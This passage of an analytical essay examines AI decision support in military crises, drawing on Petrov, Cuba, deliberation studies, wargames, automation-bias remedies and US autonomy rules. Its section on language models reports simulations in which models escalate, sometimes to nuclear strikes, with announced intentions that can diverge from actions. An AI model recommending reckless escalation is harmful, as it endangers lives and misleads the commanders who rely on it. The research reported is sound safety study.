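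People can also easily overrate the deliberations because they ended well. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that early accounts portrayed a heroic president and his brother making the aggressive Soviets back down. Irving Janis, the psychologist who popularized the term "groupthink", held up Kennedy's committee as a model of how a group should decide. A 2026 conference paper, *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues instead that faulty premises guided the committee from beginning to end. Both views can be partly right, because a group can compare its options carefully and still misunderstand its opponent.

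### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov monitored computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren sounded in his bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen. The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

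Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both had only minutes to decide, and their prior expectations made much of the difference. Petrov later explained that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed any. Both checks were quick, and they relied on his idea of how a real attack would look and on a second source that did not depend on the satellites. The crew of the Vincennes, in 1988, expected an attack and saw one in data that showed a climbing airliner.

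The Petrov case is weaker evidence that one man's doubt prevented a nuclear war. Petrov reported warnings and had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed this one on as genuine, his superiors might still have doubted it. Russian leaders faced a similar problem in 1995, when their radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. RSIS cites both episodes as evidence that people need time to reassess a warning before acting on it.

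Cases like these show what can happen but not how often, and they may be unrepresentative, because few historians would have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war. Comparing 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis also can't isolate the effect of a few extra days, because the crises differed in many other ways. Kennedy had read about 1914, for example, and both he and Khrushchev knew what nuclear weapons would do, whereas the leaders of 1914 mostly expected a short war.

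### Studies of many decisions

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, such as overlooking alternatives, neglecting the risks of the preferred choice, and never reconsidering options rejected early. Outside experts rated how each crisis ended. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

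This supports the idea that bad deliberation leads to escalation. A ranked list on a screen could plausibly produce several of these symptoms at once. But a shortage of time is not one of the seven, so a hurried group can avoid most of them and a slow group can have them all.

The correlation also has other possible explanations. A very difficult crisis could cause both confused meetings and a bad result. Historians may also search harder for mistakes when things went wrong, and the researchers depended on what historians had written. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the researchers' work on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases. He found that their sources looked incomplete given new evidence, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. One doubtful case out of 19 would not overturn the result, but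 if the sources were inadequate for the crisis historians knew best, they were probably no better for the others.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, compared the influence of situational factors, including stress and time limits, with that of the group's structure and the way its members handled information. They studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were significantly related to both national interests and the level of conflict. Situational factors mattered "very little", either for the outcome or for how well people handled information.

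This is the most direct evidence against the critics' fourth step, from haste to escalation, but thirty-one cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Most foreign policy decisions with a time limit also still allow days or at least hours. Even if cutting a deliberation from ten days to three makes little difference, cutting one from ten minutes to three might.

The result also suggests that the danger may lie more in how information is handled than in how little time commanders have. If so, software that hides a disagreement between two sensors, or drops an option before the commander sees it, could lead to escalation even when there is plenty of time. Software that found the analyst's note about Minab could reduce the risk even in a rushed decision.

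### Whether more discussion calms people down

Critics often assume that longer discussion makes leaders more cautious. One reason it might is that colleagues could correct each other's biases, several of which psychologists have found to favour hawkish choices. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) used three large group experiments to test whether discussion corrects three of these biases.

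- People take bigger risks when they are losing or expect to lose.
- People are more likely to see an act as intentional when it does them more harm.
- People think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent.

Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022) gives Joshua Kertzer's example of the second bias. We ignore a stranger who brushes past us, but suspect an attack if the same stranger slams into us. In a strait, a pilot's navigation error could look more deliberate the closer it brought the aircraft to the ship.

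Groups were just as biased as individuals. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups did about as badly as groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to fail to agree. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that being in a group may even increase the tendency to gamble when losing.

Meeting as a group therefore does not reliably curb hawkish instincts. But Kertzer and colleagues compared groups with individuals and did not test whether longer discussions led to different decisions than shorter ones. Their participants took part online and had no staff to bring them new intelligence during the discussion. Kennedy's advisers had such staff, and the new intelligence may have changed more minds than the discussion did.

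Who takes part in the deliberation also matters. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) presented records of 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimates of how hawkish 1,073 of the decision-makers were. He argued that the advisers' attitudes to force influenced what the United States did, even though the president had the final say. If so, an extra hour with hawkish advisers could make a strike more likely. Software that ranks options would add another source of advice with a built-in leaning.

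### Experts facing AI in a crisis

Unlike the studies discussed so far, the exercise behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) involved AI. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to allow. Some settings signaled resolve to the other side. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

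This was a single exploratory wargame, so it shows only that experienced players find such escalation conceivable. Because its systems acted on their own, it is more relevant to White's "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other before anyone intervenes, than to the captain, who has to press the button.

CSIS ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose rival was threatening an ally. They were randomly split into two groups. One received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown. Both groups responded to a scripted crisis that steadily escalated from a territorial dispute to attacks by the rival on Green State's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

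The two groups chose similar responses to the initial crisis. More than 60% of the players in each combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is weak because, with about 15 people in each group, even a gap of 40% against 70% would more often than not have gone undetected. The players' discussions are more informative. Players who didn't know their rival's AI capabilities wanted more diplomatic contact. They also wanted more surveillance, a risky precaution of the kind RSIS describes, and worried that the rival might misread it.

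*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) comes closer to the captain's problem. In two survey experiments, American national security experts read about crises between states. They were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This contradicts the simplest version of the critics' argument, that machine analysis makes force easier to approve. The experts may have been cautious because the tool was unfamiliar, in which case the effect could fade as officers get used to systems like Maven. Such caution is also a mistake when the machine has correctly identified a real attack.

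The other experiment's result is more worrying. The experts thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than a similar accident involving only human operators. A government that blames its software for a mistaken strike may therefore get less forgiveness than one that blames a tired officer. In the strait, if the captain fires and the other country learns that a machine labelled its lost pilot "hostile, 78%", it may find an apology harder to accept.

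None of these exercises gave some teams an AI adviser and withheld it from others under the same deadline. CSIS could adapt its game to do this by giving half the players Maven-style recommendations, but it would need to recruit many more than 29 players.

### Language models playing alone

Much of the recent alarm comes from experiments in which people made none of the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, the 2024 study that used Brecher's definition of escalation, put five language models in charge of imaginary nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the result. Over 14 simulated days, the models responded to each other by choosing from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. All of them escalated at first, and nobody found a predictable pattern in when they did. GPT-4-Base was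 the worst, and it was the only one that its developer had not trained with human feedback. Newer models have replaced all five, so the study is now mainly useful as history.

Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate follow-up experiment in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. There was a small chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more escalatory one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

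No model surrendered or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Twelve of the games in Payne's experiment had a deadline. One model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. This appears to be GPT-5.2, which won none of its open-ended games against the other models and 75% of those with a deadline. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with a deadline. These percentages come from only 12 games for each model, and the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

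The models went through the same steps every turn in both kinds of game, so the deadline did not cut their deliberation either. It changed what they stood to lose by waiting, because a model that was behind on the last turn had no later turn to recover. The German generals of 1914 faced a similar incentive. A deadline can therefore encourage escalation even when a person or model has enough time to think, and giving a commander a faster staff would not remove that incentive.

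In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) replaced extended games with a much larger number of questions. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios, varied the country that the model advised, and put each version to eight models five times. The models chose from five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, they chose one of the two nuclear answers between 8% and 23% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random choice.

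The Chinese model GLM had the highest figure, almost entirely because of threats. Gemini chose both "no escalation" (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model. An average rate can therefore make a model look safe even if it occasionally gives the most dangerous answer. The scenarios have no correct answers, so these figures can only measure a model's leanings.

The inconsistency probably matters more than the averages. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, so two officers asking the same model the same question could get different advice, and an officer who wanted a particular answer could keep asking. Three models gave nuclear answers more often when the prompt also said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The person who writes the prompt may therefore influence the advice without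 meaning to.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model advises the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional conflict. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model chooses only the tenth move, on a scale from passing to launching. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. American and Japanese staffs using the same software could therefore get opposite advice about the same crisis.

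These experiments are good evidence that language models give unstable advice about war, but poor evidence of what a commander would do with it. People may reject a reckless suggestion, as most of the West Point cadets rejected wrong advice about aircraft, or they may miss it if it looks reasonable. An earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and others found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That is a reason to keep the experts, but they were not taking the models' advice, so the wargame doesn't show how they would respond to it.

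### Why nuclear warning is the hardest case

An intercontinental missile averaging 20,000 kilometres an hour covers 10,000 kilometres in half an hour, which is roughly the flight time between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan wrote that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could hit the White House within six to eight minutes, and he wondered how anyone could apply reason with six minutes to decide. His figure is a recollection and describes the worst case. It also covers nearly the whole flight, so a president would have even less time to decide after officers had detected the missile, checked the warning and passed it on.

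The decision is this urgent only if the president wants to launch before the incoming missiles land, a policy called launch on warning. The policy is meant to let the president use land-based missiles that an attack might destroy. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a president who launches on a false alarm can't correct the mistake.

Almost any alarm is likely to be false because real attacks are so rare, which is also why a 90% score meant so little in the quiet strait. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would then be real. For half of them to be real, the system could give no more than one false alarm every 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Engineers could not test for such a low rate in advance, and there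 are no recorded nuclear missile attacks on which to train or calibrate the software.

If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original system has about a 50% chance of being real, so a president may have good reason to take it more seriously.

One of the defenders' best arguments here is that the enemy sets the deadline, so the president could probably use any minutes that AI saved to deliberate. A program that compared satellite and radar data might also have recognised the reflected sunlight in 1983 before the siren sounded. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But those people would still depend on such a program's output, which could give a president false certainty as well as more time.

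A state can also gain time by having a secure second-strike force, meaning one that could retaliate after absorbing an attack, because it doesn't have to decide before the missiles land. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confidence states have in such forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Submarines that are hard to find could therefore give a president more time to deliberate than faster software would, as long as someone with the authority to order retaliation would survive the attack. A state that fears losing its leaders or its whole arsenal in the first half hour has a much stronger reason to trust a warning of attack.

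## Which changes to displays, procedures and training help?

The best-tested remedy is to make people think about a case before they see the machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. Together, these cut the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. The participants were online workers choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. Most of the other evidence on remedies is also civilian, and some measures that critics want in headquarters, such as minimum review times and limits on approvals, are supported mainly by argument.

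Most proposals target the step at which scores and ranked options make it easier to accept a recommendation. A few try to protect the time for deliberation directly. None of the proposals slows the software's own analysis.

### A score with its conditions attached

The captain's "hostile, 78%" doesn't show where engineers tested the system. Oktenli, in *Military AI*, proposes showing every confidence score with the range of situations in which engineers validated it and a note on whether the present case falls inside that range. If it doesn't, the system's authority to act alone would shrink automatically. This is an opinion piece and reports no test, but it addresses a real fault, because a well-calibrated score can become badly wrong when a ship moves to quieter waters. An advisory system can't act alone, so the equivalent is to lower its score or withhold it.

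A captain could probably use a track record more easily than a technical description of test conditions. In a strait where 1 track in 100 is hostile, the screen might show "7 of 200 tracks with this score in comparable conditions were hostile". A captain can read that figure, 3.5%, in a few seconds, but 200 comparable tracks are hard to find. If the navy has only 12 and none was hostile, the true share could still plausibly be as high as about 22%, so the screen needs to show the number of cases as well as the percentage. The software also has to detect when a case is unlike anything in its tests, which is difficult because an attacker who imitates an airliner could look ordinary.

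Simply showing people an AI's confidence has had mixed results in tests. It helped people in *Engaging with AI*, but in the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not do measurably better than those who saw only its explanation.

Withholding AI advice on some decisions can make people who consider themselves experts more likely to accept it later. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 online participants make eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those who had seen the AI withhold advice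 switched to its recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 38% in the other group. Among everyone else, the rates were 68% for those who had seen it withhold advice and 73% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Withholding some of a system's advice could make experienced officers less likely to ignore its good warnings. But the researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so self-rated experts accepted more of the remaining advice without any evidence that it was better. A system that withheld advice in the wrong cases might gain the same extra trust. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether people would still have caught a bad recommendation.

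Withholding the score would also do nothing for a crew whose standing orders told it to assume the worst.

The change best supported by military evidence is to show the probability separately from the quality of the evidence behind it. When Friedman and Zeckhauser told officials at the National War College that more study could change an estimate, the officials became more willing to delay. The captain's screen could add a line such as "one radar, weak return, no second sensor", and an estimate of whether waiting another minute would help. Designers could derive that estimate from past tracks by counting how often the score moved by 20 points or more within a minute. But the officials were answering a survey, and a captain under threat may not read the added line.

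### Options without a favourite

A screen can list options without ranking them, or show the evidence without recommending anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested the second design on 290 British online participants, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation, and were no more accurate overall.

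The two groups made different mistakes, though. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, which tends to produce more false alarms and fewer misses. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people with no AI. In the strait, requiring less evidence would mean more shots at harmless aircraft and fewer missed attackers.

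This shift may have been an improvement, although Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". People without AI were very reluctant to say yes, with a threshold of 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and recommendations lowered it only to between 0.82 and 0.97. The shift is worth preventing where false alarms are the worse mistake. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people who differed in how well they knew this kind of puzzle.

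An unranked list of options still has to help the commander choose. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that designs meant to make people think usually explain only the machine's recommendation, which doesn't help people assess the alternatives. The captain's screen could show the evidence for and against each response. Some response must still appear first. A fixed order from least to most force would introduce some bias, but the crew would know what it was.

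Adjustable weights suit slower decisions. In the example of the strike, the blockade and waiting, a commander with a slider would see how easily the ranking changed. But a commander who had already settled on a strike could lower the weight until the strike ranked first. A headquarters could limit this by agreeing on the weights before a crisis and logging every later change. That takes hours of staff time, so it would suit a planning team but not the captain.

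Every list should include waiting and gathering information, but listing these options may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, the advice appeared automatically and people lost money for wrong answers, yet the share of questions they declined still fell from 39% to 7%.

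People with access to the AI also did worse but felt more confident. In one of the experiments without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% and average confidence more than doubled.

A film quiz is very different from a confrontation at sea, and waiting may bring new information, while saying "I don't know" does not. Still, a captain could easily pass over a bare "keep watching" at the bottom of the list in favor of a high-confidence label above it. The option would be more attractive if it included what another minute should reveal, which radio channel to try next, and the last moment at which an interceptor would still work.

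### Judging before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Such measures are called cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues applied them to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, named the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the cases. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Results for these three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

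| Naming the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Compared with showing the AI's suggestion at once, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, a gain of about 19 percentage points, though people without any AI did far better in those cases. The averages imply that forcing also lowered the share of correct answers from 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. Over all the cases, it made no difference.

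This tradeoff gets worse as the system becomes more accurate. If the same rates held with a system that is right 95 times in 100, forcing would prevent about one mistake per 100 cases and cause nearly five. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Starting a war on a false report could easily meet that test, but choosing a supply route would not. The captain's case is harder, because rejecting a correct warning could mean losing the ship. These figures are rough, but they are a reason to use forcing only for a few grave decisions.

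Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance in the timed puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, and added only about 14 seconds per puzzle. The cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered before seeing the advice. This protection is incomplete, because the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues also judged alone first and still moved about halfway towards the AI's figure.

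Users may not like the designs that protect them. Participants in the meal experiment rated forcing as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Average trust and preference didn't differ significantly, but people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Asking crews which screens they prefer might therefore be a bad way for a navy to choose them.

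The benefit also varied with participants' "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11% among participants high in this trait. The rise from 3% to 6% among those low in it could be due to chance. However, the two groups gained almost equally on naming the ingredient alone, so the difference may appear mainly on harder tasks.

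Later work is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. This task is closer to the captain's than the meal task is, because both involve predicting violence from uncertain signs. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which forcing made automation bias worse.

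*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A crew can check "no reply to three radio calls", for example, more easily than "resembles earlier attacks". This difference may be one reason for the mixed record. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried leaving gaps in the AI's explanation for people to think through themselves. In tests with 264 and 210 people, this reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but complete explanations did better.

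### Reasons, critics and waiting periods

A headquarters can also add checks after the advice appears. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, propose that military academies teach "narrative audits", which record a commander's reasoning, and "cognitive red-teaming", which makes challenging a recommendation a habit. Neither proposal has test results.

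Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested something close to such challenges, though with office work. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some reviewers had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a critical step failed or changed, some did both, and some did neither.

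People who looked for assumptions accepted the faulty plans least often, and people who asked "what if?" accepted them most often. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no extra questions. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. Reviewers rated the combined version the most helpful, although it did not produce the best results.

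Requiring officers to write a reason for accepting a recommendation could fail because they can type "agree with system". A rule requiring one relevant fact that the software did not supply would be harder to satisfy. Petrov had such a fact in 1983, when ground radar showed no missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* similarly recommends systems that let users check an output against another source. Finding the fact might take seconds if the second source is already on the screen, or an hour if it is not.

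Assigning someone to argue against the top option takes another person and perhaps a minute. In the strait, that person might point out that firing assumes the pilot can hear the radio and has chosen not to answer. But colleagues may discount the objection because they know the critic was appointed to object, and a junior officer may be reluctant to press a captain hard. Hawkish biases survived group discussion in experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, which gives some reason to doubt that an appointed critic would help, though the experiments did not test this.

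A minimum review time protects deliberation directly. The Red Cross committee wants militaries to preserve enough time for human judgement, and notes that soldiers already practise "tactical patience", slowing the tempo to reduce civilian casualties. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is the closest thing to a test, but it came before the suggestion, when people had nothing to do except form their own view. A minimum review time starts once the recommendation is on the screen, so an officer could spend it answering messages. Schafer and Crichlow's finding that time limits mattered little also suggests that extra time alone won't achieve much, so a waiting period needs a task, such as finding the independent fact.

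No single minimum time would work for every decision. Ten minutes is more than the captain has in total and far too little for a president considering war. A rule could set different minimums for different decisions and let commanders cut them short when an attack is under way. That exception is necessary, but it weakens the rule because the captain doesn't know whether an attack is under way.

Limiting how many targets each officer can approve per hour would relieve officers who face an endless queue. A limit of six an hour allows an average of ten minutes per target, but an officer could still approve all six in the first minute, so the limit needs to be combined with a minimum review time. None of the experiments discussed here tested either measure on people approving strikes.

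Too many safeguards can wear people out. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. The instructions were easy to ignore, and within months American regulators opened an investigation into the update. Officers who must justify 300 routine approvals a day will probably start typing the same sentence each time. A headquarters could avoid this by requiring written reasons and appointed critics only for decisions that start or widen hostilities.

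### Practising with faulty advice

Training is attractive because it takes no time during the crisis itself. An exercise could include deliberately wrong recommendations so that officers practise catching them. None of the military studies discussed here tested whether such training helps, and the nearest civilian results conflict. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, people who received immediate feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI.

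Benk and Miller's participants also practised for ten rounds, with feedback, using an AI that was wrong three times in ten. Afterwards, people who had seen its recommendations, with or without an explanation, accepted a theme on less evidence than before. They may have correctly learned that they had been too reluctant to accept themes. Still, the result shows that practice with an imperfect AI does not always make people more sceptical.

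Teaching people about their biases has also had mixed results, although two minutes of reading made the officials in Friedman's study less overconfident. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes in written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

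Faulty advice can also make people too distrustful. *Advice from artificial intelligence* reviews evidence that people who have seen an AI make a mistake may turn to human advice even when the AI usually does better. The Australian trainees who were warned about wrong labels in their briefing made no measurable use of the correct ones. If a third of the advice in an exercise is wrong, officers may expect the same error rate from a real system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

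Exercise designers could reduce this risk by tying the errors to conditions that officers can recognise, such as old imagery, a jammed sensor or an unfamiliar region. Officers would then learn when to doubt the system, which is more useful than distrusting it in general. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) suggests that exercises with overload and ambiguity measure how long decisions take, how often they are wrong, how quickly people recover, and how well their trust is calibrated. Kahn and colleagues add that organisations should set qualification standards for users, which Tesla's drivers never had to meet.

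### Does the slower side lose?

The main objection to all these checks is that an opponent may not use them, though this objection is much stronger in some settings than in others. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to be decisive, but still recommends direct human control for "commitment-sensitive decisions", where it helps to control escalation.

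Missile defence leaves little time for deliberation. A 30-second wait could lose the ship, so people have to decide beforehand where the system may fire automatically and at what confidence score. Some decisions in a ground battle must be made nearly as quickly. Corbett is developing planning software for such decisions and has so far reported early experiments. A unit could hardly hold a debate during this kind of fight, but it could rehearse beforehand with faulty AI advice.

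Targeting within a war usually leaves more time for review. In the earlier mobile launcher example, software left the commander 38 minutes to think, so a ten-minute review would not let the launcher escape. A fixed site that has stood for years can wait longer. Reviewing even the 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war would have required only about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts at six approvals an hour, roughly the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell. The number would triple if an analyst, a lawyer and an officer each needed ten minutes per target, and it would rise further if many targets appeared at once. The checks would mostly require more staff, so a military that has used AI to shrink its headquarters would have to restore some of the positions it cut.

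A few minutes' delay matters least when a leader is deciding whether to start a war. Kennedy took days to decide how to respond to the missiles in Cuba, and could have heard a critic's objections without harmful delay. Delay is more dangerous after a nuclear warning, which may leave only minutes to respond, or when an enemy can exploit it. An opponent who knew that a government always waited an hour could time a second attack to land within that hour. A mandatory pause should therefore apply to decisions to begin or widen a war, but not to forces defending themselves against an attack already in progress.

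### The captain's screen, redesigned

The captain in the strait has only four minutes, enough for some of these measures but not all. Suppose software has cut the preparatory work to one minute, leaving three minutes to think. The timings and the track record in the table are invented.

| Time left | What the screen shows | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Course, speed, height and radio silence, with no label or score | The captain records "hostile", "harmless" or "can't tell" |
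| 2:40 | "Score 78%. Last year, 7 of 200 such tracks here were hostile. One radar, weak return." | The captain compares this with the first judgement |
| 2:10 | Four responses, from least to most force, each with the last moment at which it can start | The captain picks one, and another officer names an assumption behind it |
| 1:40 | The live track and any reply | The crew acts and looks for new evidence |

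The four responses are to turn away and keep watching, broadcast a warning, lock on with the fire-control radar, or fire. The original screen combined the warning with the radar lock, which a military pilot could take as preparation to shoot. Separating them lets the captain gather information by broadcasting a warning without locking on.

The first three stages take 80 seconds. If the captain then turns away and broadcasts a warning, a lost pilot has 100 seconds to hear it and change course, and the captain can still fire at the end of that time. With only one minute to think, the captain might keep the first judgement and the line about past tracks, and skip the critic. If the aircraft launches a missile, the crew should abandon the procedure and defend the ship.

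The line about past tracks is the most useful part of the screen, but also the most dangerous, because its figure of seven in 200 may describe an ordinary year. This is a week of high tension, when the same score could mean a much higher chance of attack, so the screen should show a range, even though a range takes longer to read.

A navy could test this design cheaply in a simulator by giving half its crews the original screen and half the new one. Some runs would need a lost pilot and others a real attacker, because a screen that discouraged every crew from firing would appear to work perfectly if all the aircraft were harmless.

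## What do military rules and international agreements require?

None of the main rules and agreements on military AI sets a minimum time for deliberation. Most require a person to approve an attack or answer for it, and a captain who fires after three seconds can meet that requirement as fully as one who takes four minutes. The law of armed conflict comes closest to protecting time for deliberation, because it can require an attacker to check again or wait.

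| Rule | Legal force | Covers decision support? | Protects time to deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Binding inside the Pentagon | Mostly not | No |
| US memo on responsible AI, 2021 | Guidance | Yes | No |
| US joint targeting doctrine, 2026 | Official guidance | Yes | No, it expects a faster tempo |
| Law of armed conflict | Binding on states | Yes, when it informs an attack | Indirectly |
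| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not legally binding | Yes | No, it relies on training |
| Draft UN text on autonomous weapons | Under negotiation | No | No |
| Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons | Not legally binding | In part | No |

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It is the revised version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, and took effect on 25 January 2023. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend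 crewed ships against sudden attack are exempt because such attacks leave little time.

Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". An army colonel made a similar claim about the 2012 version, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The 2023 revision did not add a requirement for a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Someone who set the conditions for automatic fire hours earlier can therefore have exercised the "appropriate" level of judgement.

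The larger gap concerns advisory software. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They believe policymakers have given these tools little attention because of a mistaken assumption that human judgement remains intact when a system only influences the use of force.

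Their argument is mostly right, but the boundary of the directive's coverage is odd. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention. It probably covers software that labels a target "hostile, 78%" if that software is part of the captain's interceptor system, but not if a separate program such as Maven sends the label to the same screen, even though the captain would react in the same way. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive also excludes cyber capabilities.

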